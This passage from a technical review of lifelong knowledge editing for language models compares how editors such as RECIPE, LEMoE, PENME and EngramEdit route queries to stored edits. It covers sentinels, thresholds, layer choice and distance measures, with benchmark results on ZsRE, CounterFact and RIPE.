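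The editor LEMoE adds a new expert for each batch of edits and freezes the earlier ones. Each expert gets a key vector k_i, which LEMoE also freezes after the batch. For a new prompt, LEMoE averages the token embeddings and passes the result through a small network to get a vector v. The expert weights are a softmax over the products k_i · v, and LEMoE uses the top expert. It routes prompts the same way in training and testing.

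Routing can change even when the keys are frozen. The network that produces v apparently keeps training, so an old question's v can shift. Adding keys can also change the routing, even if v and the old keys stay the same. If a question scores 2.0 with the correct expert's key and 2.3 with a key added later, it goes to the later expert.

Wang and Li reduce this risk by clustering the edits so that each batch contains similar questions and different batches have less in common. In a conventional mixture of experts, changing the order of the same 100 edits moved performance between roughly 30 and 90 points. But clustering requires the full list of edits in advance, which an editor receiving corrections over time doesn't have.

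*LEMoE* also compares its router with a conventional router and with that of its predecessor, *MEMoE* (2024), which uses named-entity embeddings to guide each token to an expert. The comparison used 1,000 ZsRE edits to LLaMA-2-7B.

| Version | Reliability | Generalization |
|---|---|---|
| LEMoE | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| LEMoE without clustering | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| LEMoE with MEMoE's router | 0.72 | 0.48 |
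| LEMoE with a conventional router | 0.70 | 0.43 |

The key-based router helps on both measures, but LEMoE still scores 23 points lower on rewordings than on the edited questions. The difference for WISE was five points with the same model, dataset and number of edits. LEMoE's router was also tested on a small scale, because hardware limits allowed only five experts, each trained on 200 edits.

### Routers that stay fixed

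One way to prevent forgetting is to finish training the router before the edits begin. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing for Vision Language Models with Low-Rank Mixture-of-Experts* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does this for models that take images as well as text. In its editor, LiveEdit, one trained network generates a low-rank expert for each edit, and another computes two keys, one for the relevant part of the image and one for the prompt. A new edit adds an expert and its keys without retraining either network, so earlier keys and the way LiveEdit computes queries stay the same.

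LiveEdit first discards experts whose image keys match the input less well than a learned reference vector does. It then mixes the remaining experts according to their text similarity z_i:

weight_i = sigmoid(z_i) × softmax(z)_i

The softmax compares the remaining experts with one another, while the sigmoid measures each match on its own. If only one expert remains and its similarity is −3, the softmax alone would give it a weight of 1, but the sigmoid reduces that to about 0.05. LiveEdit can therefore fade out a poor match gradually, which ELDER's Hamming rule can't do. Like SERAC, though, it needs a training set of example edits first.

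*Tackling Multimodal Learning Challenges with Mixture-of-Expert* (2026), a survey, groups LiveEdit with Multi-MELO, which also retrieves a low-rank expert for each edit, and TIME, which uses more compact experts to slow storage growth. SoLA avoids training a router by freezing its keys and blocks, but this brings back the sharp boundary around each key that ELDER was meant to remove.

A router can also keep learning under constraints. *R^2MoE* (2025) trains each new version of its router partly to reproduce the previous version's choices, a technique called distillation. It was designed to learn new concepts one after another rather than to edit facts, so its value for a router like ELDER's is untested.

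*MoEEdit* (2026) deals with a related problem in language models that already contain experts, where changing some weights can alter which experts the model uses. It limits this drift by including a projection step in its edits. After 1,000 edits to Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses eight experts per token, the experts chosen before and after editing overlapped by more than 88% on average.

A stable router must still recognise inputs that need no edit. *When to Write and When to Suppress* (2026) compared rules for this decision and found that the best one depended on the dataset. A router based on the text encoder BGE worked best on ZsRE and on MQuAKE-CF, a set of questions that require several reasoning steps. On CounterFact, the same router sent too many neighbouring prompts to the edits, and locality on prompts that needed no edit fell to 0.49. A harder CounterFact test included questions about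 an edited subject but a different relation. Matching on the subject alone made the right choice 79% of the time, against about 99% for the best router. ELDER's general tasks contain few such questions, so its scores there are little evidence of how its Hamming rule would handle them.

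## How does a knowledge sentinel decide whether to retrieve an edit?

RECIPE looks up edits by comparing texts. It stores a key for each edit, plus a vector called the knowledge sentinel, and uses an edit only if its key matches the question better than the sentinel does. Chen and colleagues finish training the whole router before the first edit arrives, so later edits can't make it forget earlier ones, as can happen with ELDER's router.

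### From an edit to a key and a prompt

RECIPE's side memory is a table with a key and a short prompt for each edit. It adds the Berkner Island edit in four steps:

1. Join the question and its new answer into one piece of text.
2. Run the text through RoBERTa, a text encoder separate from the model being edited, and combine the maximum, minimum and average of its output vectors.
3. Pass the result through a small network to get the key r_k, a vector of 4,096 numbers.
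4. Pass the key through another small network to get the prompt p_k.

The prompt consists of three vectors, each the same size as the language model's word embeddings. RECIPE places them in front of the question as if they were extra tokens. When Chen and colleagues tried other lengths, a single vector hurt generalization, while more than three slightly improved reliability and generalization but lowered locality.

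For LLaMA-2-7B, a key and its prompt together contain 16,384 numbers, slightly more than a rank-1 LoRA block for one value matrix. Adding an edit requires no gradient steps and takes about 0.008 seconds, compared with 12.5 seconds for GRACE in the same test.

### A threshold for each query

A new question goes through the same RoBERTa encoder and then through a network of its own, which produces a query vector r_q in the same space as the keys. The match score is the dot product of the query and a key. The sentinel begins as ten trainable token embeddings, which RECIPE processes as if they were the text of an edit to get a vector r_Θ. If j is the edit with the highest score, RECIPE uses

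prompt p_j if r_q · r_j > r_q · r_Θ, and no prompt otherwise.

Without a prompt, the original model answers the unchanged question. The sentinel vector is the same for every query, but the threshold r_q · r_Θ depends on the query.

Suppose the Berkner Island edit has the key (4, 0), a second edit has the key (0, 4), and the sentinel is (4, 1). One query loosely rewords the edited question. The other asks who discovered Berkner Island, and the edit shouldn't change the answer to that.

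| Query | Query vector | Score with edit 1 | Score with edit 2 | Score with sentinel | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose rewording | (3, −4) | 12 | −16 | 8 | Use edit 1 |
| Who discovered it? | (4, 3) | 16 | 12 | 19 | Use no edit |

The unrelated question has the higher score with edit 1, perhaps because it names the island in the same way. A fixed threshold would have to be below 12 to accept the rewording and at least 16 to reject the unrelated question, so no fixed threshold works for both. Cosine similarity, which ignores length, wouldn't help here because both query vectors have length 5. Their cosines with the key are 0.6 for the rewording and 0.8 for the unrelated question.

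The sentinel acts as one more entry in the table, with an empty prompt. RECIPE searches for the highest-scoring entry, and if that is the sentinel, it applies no edit. RECIPE therefore needs only one search to decide both whether to use an edit and which one. The length of the query vector doesn't affect the result, because doubling it doubles every score, including the sentinel's.

### How training places the sentinel

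RECIPE's training data gives each edit a rewording and an unrelated question. The router learns from batches of eight edits, using a contrastive loss:

δ(q, k₊, K) = −log [exp(q · k₊) / Σ exp(q · k)], where the sum runs over all keys k in the set K.

The loss falls as the query q's score with its target k₊ rises relative to its scores with K's other members. Chen and colleagues apply this loss in three situations.

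| Question | Target | Set K |
|---|---|---|
| Edited question or its rewording | The key of its own edit | All eight keys and the sentinel |
| Unrelated question | The sentinel | All eight keys and the sentinel |
| Edited question or its rewording, with its own edit left out | The sentinel | The other seven keys and the sentinel |

Together these losses push an edited question to score highest with its own edit, next highest with the sentinel, and lowest with other edits. Suppose the Berkner Island question scores 5 with its own edit, 3 with the sentinel and 4 with an edit about another island. The loss in the first row of the table is only 0.41, because the question's own edit already scores highest. The third row leaves that edit out, and its loss is 1.31 because the question would retrieve the other island's edit instead of the sentinel. If the other edit's score falls to 1, the two losses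 drop to 0.14 and 0.13.

Unlike WISE's margin loss, RECIPE's training compares edits with one another, so RECIPE learns directly that questions of the same form can need different edits.

A separate loss trains the prompts. It raises the probability of the new answer to the edited question and its rewording, and penalises any change in the model's predictions when the prompt precedes an unrelated question. A false match may therefore do no damage, so locality scores probably understate how often the sentinel retrieves a prompt for an unrelated question.

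The language model stays frozen throughout. Training adjusts RoBERTa, the small networks and the sentinel, which together have about 250 million parameters for LLaMA-2-7B. Training takes roughly three days on one data-center GPU.

### Results as the store fills

After 1,000 ZsRE edits to LLaMA-2-7B, RECIPE scored 96.30% on reliability, 95.27% on generalization and 99.98% on locality. After 10,000 edits, its reliability was still 93.79%, compared with 88.80% for LTE, an editor that fine-tunes the whole model to follow edits written out in its prompt.

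Locality was lower on the other two datasets, CounterFact and RIPE. RIPE tests whether an edit carries over to related facts and aliases and leaves other facts with the same subject or relation unchanged.

| Edits | ZsRE locality | CounterFact locality | RIPE locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.96% | 99.01% | 99.78% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 98.70% | 99.02% |
| 100 | 99.98% | 96.53% | 95.60% |
| 1,000 | 99.98% | 93.66% | 92.35% |

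The decision rule would produce this decline. Adding a key can raise an unrelated question's best score but never lower it, while the question's score with the sentinel stays the same. Training also compares the sentinel with only eight edits at a time. If each key independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of outscoring the sentinel on an unrelated question, a false match would occur 0.08% of the time with eight keys, 10% with 1,000 and 63% with 10,000. Real keys aren't independent, so these figures only illustrate the direction. ZsRE, which has easier locality questions, shows no decline.

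To test the sentinel, Chen and colleagues replaced it with a fixed similarity threshold. At 1,000 edits, average generalization across the three datasets fell from 92.34% to 86.63%, and average locality fell from 95.36% to 88.55%. A badly placed threshold would normally lower only one of these, so the drop in both suggests that the scores separated the questions less well. But this version also lost the sentinel's part of the training loss, including the comparisons in which an edit is left out, so the ablation shows the combined benefit of the sentinel and its training. Changing only the decision rule and keeping the trained encoder would show how much the per-query threshold contributes.

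### Gates that replaced the sentinel

Later editors have used both fixed and per-query thresholds. *Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs* (2025) introduces *RILKE*, which uses an edit only if its similarity to the query reaches a fixed threshold of 0.9. This rule sent over 93% of reworded queries to the right module and rejected over 98% of irrelevant ones. Few editors report such direct measurements of routing. RILKE's results show that a fixed threshold can work well when different questions have clearly different vectors.

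A fixed threshold fails when wrong matches score as high as right ones. Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, found this problem in INLAY, an editor that stores answers in a table and looks them up with a sentence encoder. On the multi-step questions of MQuAKE-CF, raising a confidence threshold from 0.85 to 0.97 changed no decisions, because the wrong retrievals already scored above 0.97.

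What helped in a separate test was a margin over the runner-up. If s₁ and s₂ are the two highest scores, INLAY uses the top edit only when

s₁ − s₂ > m.

With 400 edits to GPT2-XL, raising m from 0 to 0.15 increased locality from 0.57 to 1.00. Like RECIPE's threshold, the threshold here, s₂ + m, varies by query, but it comes from the stored edits and needs no trained sentinel. It can rise as edits are added, because more keys tend to raise the second-best score, s₂, whereas RECIPE's threshold for a given query stays the same.

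If a store holds two wordings of the same edit, both score high and their scores differ little, so the margin rule rejects a correct match unless it groups the wordings first. The rule also has no second score to compare when the store holds only one edit.

Singh also tested a case that RECIPE trains for but the original benchmark queries leave out, where an edited question arrives but its edit is missing (the third row of RECIPE's training table). In the original test of 1,689 queries about edited facts, declining to use an edit was never the only correct action. After Singh deleted the query's own edit for about half of them, declining was the only correct action for 52 queries.

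In *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, Jung, Lee and Lim (2026) present LightEdit, an editor that uses a classifier instead of a sentinel. LightEdit retrieves five candidate edits, and XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual text encoder, processes each one together with the question to estimate the probability that it is relevant. LightEdit then adds the text of every candidate with a probability above 0.5 to the prompt and lowers the probability of the old answer.

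LightEdit uses the same threshold for all queries, but its classifier can consider the wording of both the query and the edit before scoring them. RECIPE has to compress each text into a vector before comparing them, so it needs a flexible threshold more. LightEdit's classifier was correct on 100% of ZsRE pairs, 96% of RIPE pairs and 83% of CounterFact pairs. Without it, LightEdit's locality on ZsRE fell from 99.7% to 46.1%.

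Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Language Models with Real-time Knowledge Editing*, found an even larger effect with KEDAS, which follows retrieval with a trained BERT classifier. They tested it on CRAFT, a dataset of Chinese official statistics and company accounts. Removing the classifier cut locality on general questions from 100% to 11% for the statistics and 8% for the accounts. The drop is so large partly because a match in KEDAS also switches on a LoRA adapter, which changes how the model answers. RECIPE's prompts are trained with a loss term that limits this kind of harm.

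Other designs learn different parts of the gate. *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025) learns a single cutoff and puts every example that scores above it into the prompt, so the number of examples varies by query. For models that also take images, *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) trains a small network on top of a frozen image-and-text encoder to separate questions inside the edit scope from those outside it.

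None of these experiments compares different gates while keeping the encoder and editing method fixed, so they are much stronger evidence for using a gate than for using any particular one.

### Reading the question with a separate encoder

RECIPE routes inputs with an encoder trained to bring rewordings close to their edit, whereas WISE, GRACE and MELO route by the edited model's own activations. A decoder-only model learns those activations to predict the next token, which doesn't require two wordings of a question to end in similar states. In the LadderEdit experiment, however, even a text encoder that wasn't trained to bring rewordings close to their edit did well.

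Singh chose a text encoder for INLAY partly because its keys stay valid if the base model changes. RECIPE benefits less from its encoder in this respect, because it trains the encoder jointly with prompts made for one particular language model. Switching to a new model means retraining the encoder, which makes every stored key obsolete. An operator would then need the original text of each edit to rebuild the table. Singh avoids a similar problem by compressing INLAY's keys with a fixed random matrix, which never needs retraining.

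WISE's activation gap measures what an edit would do inside the model, while RECIPE's score reflects only how well two texts match. This may hurt RECIPE on questions that follow from an edit without restating it. With one edit stored, its generalization was 99.0% on ZsRE but 89.6% on RIPE, which includes such questions. The failures could come from the retrieval or from prompts that the model doesn't reason with well.

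Questions about the same subject as a stored edit but a different relation are hard to reject because they look like matches. INLAY also checks whether a question concerns the stored relation, but in a separate test this check reduced unwanted matches only from 97% to 67%.

### Does the router need to have seen similar edits?

RECIPE's encoder depends on its training examples. Wang and colleagues object that RECIPE, LTE and similar editors need extensive training on edits from the relevant domain, even though "we cannot predict the domain of upcoming edits". RECIPE's original results don't show how well it handles edits from unfamiliar domains, because Chen and colleagues trained it on the training sets of the same three benchmarks they used for testing.

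Jung and colleagues report that RECIPE degrades substantially on datasets it wasn't trained on. They also reran it on LLaMA-3.1-8B with 1,000 edits.

| Dataset and run | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE, original on LLaMA-2-7B | 96.3% | 95.3% | 100.0% |
| ZsRE, rerun on LLaMA-3.1-8B | 92.3% | 91.6% | 97.5% |
| CounterFact, original | 96.4% | 96.0% | 93.7% |
| CounterFact, rerun | 88.9% | 80.0% | 61.1% |
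| RIPE, original | 95.6% | 85.5% | 92.4% |
| RIPE, rerun | 56.8% | 50.5% | 56.8% |

Jung and colleagues say they followed RECIPE's published training protocol, including its datasets. If so, RECIPE had trained on RIPE, and its drop there isn't a failure to transfer. The newer model doesn't explain the drop either, because the rerun did just as badly on GPT-J, an older model that Chen and colleagues had also used. On RIPE with GPT-J, RECIPE scored 58.1% for reliability, 48.3% for generalization and 39.8% for locality. Nor does the benchmark itself explain the drop, since LTE's reliability on RIPE was above 99% on both models. A difference between the two groups' training or test runs seems more likely, but Jung and colleagues don't identify one.

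The two example failures have different causes. In one, RECIPE retrieved the correct edit about a singer's voice, but the model still gave the old answer. The other was a routing error, in which RECIPE retrieved an edit about the headquarters of the charity WaterAid for a question about who created a Microsoft web framework, and the model answered "Netherlands". Counting both kinds of failure across the dataset would show whether the sentinel or the prompts caused most of the decline.

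Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test of transfer in *UniEdit*, using SERAC, which also learns from example edits. They built a benchmark of 311,000 edits across 25 domains, then trained SERAC on one domain at a time and tested it on others. SERAC did best on the domain it had trained on, and training on related domains helped. For example, training on chemistry improved results in biology. Generalization was much worse than after training on all domains, while locality varied little. This supports the objection where the training data is narrow, but it also suggests training on many domains as a remedy.

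A classifier may need fewer training examples if it starts from a well-trained encoder. Jung and colleagues trained LightEdit's classifier on only 1,000 examples from ZsRE, CounterFact and RIPE, then tested it on UniEdit without further training. It scored 99.3% on reliability, 83.3% on generalization and 92.4% on locality. SERAC scored 99.0%, 83.7% and 84.3% on the same model in the original UniEdit results. These tests apparently applied one edit at a time, so the classifier didn't have to reject thousands of competing edits.

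Singh trained a small predictor on CounterFact and a set of Wikipedia updates to judge whether a retrieval was reliable, using features such as the top edit's lead over the other candidates. The resulting signal depended little on the subject matter and transferred to MQuAKE-CF, which was not in the training data. There, the predictor ranked a reliable retrieval above an unreliable one about 96% of the time.

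Training on the right domain isn't always enough, either. Tang and colleagues trained KEDAS's classifier on CRAFT's own training data, yet KEDAS scored only 62.5% on temporal locality for company accounts, compared with 100% for official statistics. Judging by its name, temporal locality seems to test figures from other periods, which would differ from an edit by little more than a date. Tang and colleagues suspect that the classifier generalizes poorly in such cases. An operator who can't collect training edits from a future domain could still collect near misses like these, which may be more useful than additional unrelated questions.

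## Which layers and token positions give keys that survive rewording?

Editors that route inputs by the hidden states of the model they edit have to choose which layer and token position to read. The layer determines how far the model has processed the words, and the position determines which words the hidden state can reflect.

### What the layer tests moved

Wang and colleagues tested WISE's side memory at early, middle and late layers of LLaMA-2-7B, using ZsRE. Layers 0, 1 and 31 failed, with locality as low as 0.096, so at worst editing changed more than 90% of the unrelated answers. Middle layers did better, and layer 26 gave about 80% reliability and generalization with locality of 1.00. They suggest that the early layers hold basic grammatical information and that the last layer controls the output too directly.

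The test doesn't show which layer gives the best routing signal, because WISE computes its routing score from the matrix it edits, so changing the layer moves both the edit and the router. An unrelated answer changes only if the router picks the side memory and the side memory then alters the answer. Both could be more likely at layer 0. A change there passes through 31 more layers before it reaches the output. If the neurons at that layer are less active, training also has to change the weights more to push an edit's score above the margin of 20. Counting the unrelated questions that crossed the threshold at each layer would distinguish bad routing from a bad place to edit.

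MELO's keys and LoRA blocks sit at different layers, so the key layer can be changed without moving the LoRA blocks. Yu and colleagues took MELO's keys from layers 0, 2 and 4 of T5-Small and compared the results on ZsRE. Layer 4 was best for both edit success and locality. Edit success varied little across the three layers, but locality dropped sharply with layer 0. They conclude that any layer after the first works, as long as it comes before the LoRA blocks. In their published settings for T5-Large, MELO reads its key at block 4 of the encoder and edits blocks 22 and 23. For GPT2-XL, it reads its key at layer 35 and edits layers 36 and 37.

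This is a better test of key quality than WISE's, but Yu and colleagues discuss only edit success and locality, so it gives no direct evidence about rewordings. The radius may also have affected the result, because Yu and colleagues don't mention adjusting MELO's starting radius of 75 for each layer. If distances between prompts are half as large at layer 0 as at layer 4, a radius of 75 at layer 0 is as loose as 150 at layer 4, and more unrelated questions will match regardless of what the vectors encode.

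Later work has mostly kept to late layers by convention. Fang and colleagues placed GRACE, WISE and their own editor, HoReN, at layer 29 of the LLaMA-3 models, layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B and layer 56 of a 64-layer Qwen model, without testing other layers. For GPT-OSS-20B, they had HoReN read from an attention step instead of the usual feed-forward network. Its generalization score there was 0.66 to 0.69, compared with 0.89 to 0.95 on three other models at the same edit counts. Fang and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the attention step, but the model also differs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

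### The last token, the subject or an average

In a decoder-only model, only the last token's state can reflect the whole prompt, and GRACE, MELO and ELDER all use it. But two prompts with the same meaning can produce very different last-token states.

ROME makes its edit at the last token of the subject's name because, in its account of factual recall, the neuron activations at that token act as a key, and the value matrix returns what the model knows about the subject. MEMIT uses the same token. Fang and colleagues applied ROME at layer 5 in their LLaMA experiments.

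Words after the subject can't affect a key taken at the subject's last token. This helps with some rewordings, but it also gives some different questions the same key. "Berkner Island is on the continent of" and "Berkner Island was discovered by" produce the same state at "Island", because the model has read the same words up to that point, so a lookup that used this state as its key would treat the two prompts as the same. The lookup would also need to find the subject in every incoming question, because users don't mark it as the benchmarks do. ROME doesn't need to find the subject in incoming questions, since it has no lookup and its changed matrix processes every token.

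HoReN averages the states of the last 60% of the prompt's tokens. The table shows which words each kind of key would use for a CounterFact edit and its rewording, counting each word as one token.

| Key | Edit: "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" | Rewording: "Danielle Darrieux spoke the language" |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | "is" | "language" |
| Last subject token | "Darrieux", after "The mother tongue of Danielle" | "Darrieux", after "Danielle" |
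| Average of last 60% | "of Danielle Darrieux is" | "spoke the language" |

The average for the rewording leaves out the name, although the states of later words can still carry information about it. For the Berkner Island question and its rewording, the last 60% of each prompt includes the name. ZsRE's back-translated rewordings often keep the original order like this, which favours a key taken from the end of the prompt.

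Fang and colleagues tested HoReN at layer 29 of LLaMA-3.1-8B with ten suffix lengths, from the last 10% of the prompt's tokens to the whole prompt. The table gives the results after 1,000 ZsRE edits.

| Share of tokens averaged | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|
| Last 10% to 30% | 0.47 to 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Last 60% | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Last 80% or more | About 0.93 | 0.74 to 0.84 |

Reliability stayed close to 1.00 throughout. Across runs of 100, 500 and 1,000 edits, the 60% setting gave generalization of 0.88 to 0.93 and locality of at least 0.99, and settings from 50% to 70% worked nearly as well. The last 10% of a short question is only about one token, so the low end of the sweep is close to a last-token key.

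Fang and colleagues attribute both kinds of failure to which tokens are averaged. The average over a short suffix reflects how the sentence ends, so rewordings fail to match. A long suffix includes opening words that many questions share, so unrelated questions match.

The threshold could also explain these results. HoReN accepts a match if the cosine similarity is above a fixed value, 0.85 for this model. Averaging more tokens tends to make all prompts look more alike, which has the same effect as lowering the threshold. A lower threshold would also raise generalization and then reduce locality. Fang and colleagues don't report choosing a new threshold for each suffix length. Doing so would show whether the 60% average is better at separating rewordings from unrelated questions or only suits a threshold of 0.85.

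The sweep also covers only one layer and one dataset. With the same 60% setting, HoReN's generalization after 1,000 WikiBigEdit edits was 0.75. Fang and colleagues suggest that longer questions, with several names or dates, may need keys from more than one layer or from selected words.

Averaging does little without a suitable matching rule. When Fang and colleagues used the same 60% average in GRACE, its generalization was 0.06 or 0.07, compared with 0.05 or 0.06 in their standard GRACE runs. HoReN's gain depends on comparing vector directions and moving each query slightly towards similar keys before matching.

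### When an unrelated question shares more words

An edit to "The twin city of Pittsburgh is" should also apply to "Pittsburgh is a twin city of" but not to "The twin city of Portsmouth is". In a model's hidden states, the Portsmouth prompt is often closer to the edited prompt than the rewording is. In *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing*, Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues (2024) call this lexical bias. It is a problem for any lookup that relies on distance, because a radius large enough to include the rewording also includes the unrelated prompt.

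To measure the bias, Rizwan and colleagues took 500 CounterFact edits, each with a rewording and an unrelated prompt that shared many of its words, and counted how often the unrelated prompt was closer to the edit than the rewording was. At layer 2, this happened for 46% of the edits on T5-Small, 11% on LLaMA-2-7B and 10% on GPT2-XL. The bias was generally low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell slightly towards the end, though the first layer did not fit this pattern in most models. They suggest that early states still mostly describe individual tokens and that attention later blends them together.

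This seems to conflict with the WISE and MELO tests, which favour later layers. The first layer does poorly in all three, but they measure different things. WISE needs a layer where an edit works well, and an early layer may be poor for that even if it is best for telling Pittsburgh from Portsmouth. MELO's locality questions share few words with the edits, so they don't test lexical bias. Rizwan and colleagues used only unrelated prompts with similar wording, and they averaged over all tokens unless the model had a special token for the whole sentence. Their percentages therefore don't describe the last-token keys that GRACE and MELO use.

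How well keys appear to survive rewording depends heavily on the benchmark. Rizwan and colleagues compared prompts by their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words two prompts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. An edit and its rewording scored 0.40 on both CounterFact and ZsRE. An edit and its unrelated prompt scored 0.43 on CounterFact but only 0.09 on ZsRE, so a router that only counted shared words would do quite well on ZsRE.

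This helps explain the early success of GRACE and MELO on T5. Rizwan and colleagues ran both editors on T5-Small, with 2,000 CounterFact edits and 1,000 ZsRE edits.

| Editor | CounterFact generalization | CounterFact locality | ZsRE generalization | ZsRE locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| MELO | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.64 |

T5-Small had by far the strongest lexical bias of the three models, yet both editors recognised nearly every ZsRE rewording with it. A large radius does little harm on ZsRE because few unrelated questions lie near the keys. On CounterFact, no radius tested worked for either editor. The settings also matter. GRACE recognised 63% of CounterFact rewordings on LLaMA-2-7B in ELDER's experiments but only 0.2% in these experiments.

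### Learning a space for the keys

Rizwan and colleagues' own editor, PENME, passes the model's hidden states through a small trained network before comparing them. This two-layer "projector" outputs a vector the same size as its input. PENME stores each edit's projected vector as its key and projects each new query the same way.

The projector learns from pairs of prompts. If d is the distance between the projected vectors of an edit and another prompt, the loss for the pair is

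½ d² if the other prompt is a rewording, and ½ [max(0, m − d)]² if it is unrelated.

The first part of the loss pulls rewordings towards the edit, and the second pushes unrelated prompts away until they are at least a distance m from it. With m = 40, the value Rizwan and colleagues chose, a rewording at distance 10 has a loss of 50, and so does an unrelated prompt at distance 30. An unrelated prompt at distance 45 has no loss. The training pairs also include edits that resemble one another, so that a rewording of one edit doesn't match another. A similarity cutoff of 0.75 left few of these pairs, and training was unstable. Training was more stable with a cutoff of 0.6.

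On held-out CounterFact prompts, projection reduced the share of edits with a closer unrelated prompt from 46% to 6.4% on T5-Small, from 10% to 2.8% on GPT2-XL and from 11% to 0% on LLaMA-2-7B. Distances on LLaMA-2-7B averaged 0.25 for unseen rewordings and 1.38 for unseen unrelated prompts. The ranges still overlapped, with the farthest rewording at 1.59 and the nearest unrelated prompt at 0.62, so no single threshold would be right for every edit. PENME sets one for each edit, at the distance of its farthest training rewording plus a small allowance. On T5-Small the two averages were 0.49 and 0.53, which leaves much less room for a threshold.

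For the main results, the projector was trained all at once on the same edits that PENME stores. In a lifelong setting, later edits aren't available when the projector is first trained, and retraining it for each new edit would change the keys. Rizwan and colleagues therefore also tested a frozen projector, trained beforehand on 2,000 other CounterFact edits. Both versions in the table use LLaMA-2-7B.

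| Projector | CounterFact generalization | CounterFact locality | ZsRE generalization | ZsRE locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the stored edits | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Frozen, trained on other CounterFact edits | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.72 |

These scores measure routing directly, because a rewording counts as a success only if it falls within the threshold of its own edit. The frozen projector transfers well to new CounterFact edits. Its drop on ZsRE is more surprising, since ZsRE's unrelated questions are easy to tell from the edits by their words alone. The projector had learned to push away close neighbours such as the Portsmouth prompt, but this apparently didn't teach it to reject unfamiliar kinds of questions. Training on both kinds of unrelated prompt would be simple to try.

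Projection also makes the choice of layer less important. When Rizwan and colleagues trained a separate projector on each layer of T5-Small, using 500 CounterFact samples, the scores were similar, though later layers took longer to train. Recognition still depended partly on wording. On LLaMA-2-7B, the rewordings that PENME recognised had a word-overlap score of about 0.63 with their edits, compared with about 0.50 for those it missed.

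### Using the words themselves as the key

Some recent models have a built-in lookup table. At each token, the model retrieves a learned vector for the exact sequence of the last few tokens, called an n-gram. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses this memory to edit LongCat-Flash-Lite, which has 31.4 billion of its 68.5 billion parameters in n-gram vectors. The editor stores its changes separately, one vector per edited n-gram, and leaves the original model unchanged. The n-grams act as the keys of a side memory. Because a key must match exactly, the editor doesn't need a distance measure or a threshold.

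EngramEdit changes the n-grams of two, three and four tokens that end at the last token of the subject's name. If each word is one token, the Berkner Island question uses "Berkner Island", "is Berkner Island" and "continent is Berkner Island". Its usual rewording, "On which continent is Berkner Island located?", contains all three, so it gets the whole edit. "Who discovered Berkner Island?" contains only "Berkner Island".

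To cover other wordings, the model first writes four rewordings of each edit, with varied words just before the subject. EngramEdit then finds a change δ to the memory's output that produces the new answer across all these wordings. Finally, it divides δ among the n-grams. If u_j is the change to n-gram j and λ_j its penalty, EngramEdit minimises

Σ_p || Σ_j A_pj u_j − δ_p ||² + Σ_j λ_j ||u_j||²,

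where A_pj is 1 if wording p contains n-gram j and 0 otherwise, and δ_p is the change that wording p needs. Shorter and more common n-grams have larger penalties, because unrelated text is more likely to contain them.

With the published settings, if a single wording's n-grams are all rare, the two-token n-gram receives roughly 8% of the intended change, the three-token one 31% and the four-token one 57%. The question about who discovered the island would get only 8% of the edit. But if five wordings share the name and nothing else, the name's share rises to about 31%, because a change there helps all five. Covering more wordings therefore moves more of the edit into questions about other facts. CounterFact's unrelated prompts don't measure this effect, because they ask about other subjects.

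After 2,000 edits, EngramEdit succeeded on 97.0% of held-out rewordings in CounterFact and 93.7% in ZsRE. Success on CounterFact means the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. A simpler method that fine-tuned n-gram vectors at the same token, using only the original wording, scored 59.1% and 56.5% on the rewordings. On the edited CounterFact prompts, it did almost as well as EngramEdit.

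Cai and colleagues found that half of the generalization failures came from the roughly 2% of held-out CounterFact rewordings that contained none of the n-grams changed for their fact. Since 3% of rewordings failed overall, about a quarter of those without a shared n-gram must have succeeded, compared with about 98.5% of the rest. The estimate of a quarter is imprecise because it is calculated from rounded figures, but the difference is large. Some successes without a match would be expected, since the model preferred the new answer for 11% of rewordings before any editing.

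A further test confirms that the matches make the edits succeed. Switching off the changed n-grams for one fact removed nearly all of the edit's effect on both the original prompt and rewordings, while switching off the same number of other edited n-grams made no difference.

False matches cause most of the damage to unrelated answers. Cai and colleagues report that over 92% of new errors on unrelated prompts occurred when the prompt activated at least one edited vector. A high figure is expected, because nothing else in the model changes. It doesn't show how often an accidental match causes an error, which would require also counting the matches that left the answer correct.

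Even on ZsRE, only about 87% of the unrelated questions that the model had answered correctly before 2,000 edits were still correct afterwards. A question can match an edit exactly on two tokens and have nothing else in common with it, and the lookup has no second check to reject the match.

Exact keys can also miss a question that depends on an edited fact without naming its subject. In Cai and colleagues' test on MQuAKE questions that need two facts, EngramEdit's accuracy was 9.5% when the model answered directly and 36.9% when it wrote out its reasoning first. They suggest that the missing subjects appear in the written reasoning, which brings the edited n-grams into the text and activates the edits.

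## Which ways of comparing a query with stored edits tolerate rewording?

Even with good hidden states, a lookup can fail to match a reworded query because of how it compares those states. GRACE uses Euclidean distance, which combines differences in the vectors' direction and length.

### Distance and direction

If θ is the angle between a query q and a key k, then

||q − k||² = (||q|| − ||k||)² + 2 ||q|| ||k|| (1 − cos θ).

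The first term depends only on the two lengths. The second is zero when the vectors point the same way. In this two-dimensional example, the key is (6, 8), which has length 10.

| Input | Vector | Length | Cosine with key | Distance from key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | (10, 12) | 15.6 | 0.999 | 5.7 |
| Unrelated question | (10, 5) | 11.2 | 0.89 | 5.0 |

The rewording points in almost exactly the same direction as the key, but it is farther from the key than the unrelated question is, so any radius that includes the rewording also includes the unrelated question. The difference in vector length accounts for 31.6 of the rewording's squared distance of 32. A cosine threshold of 0.95 would accept the rewording and reject the unrelated question.

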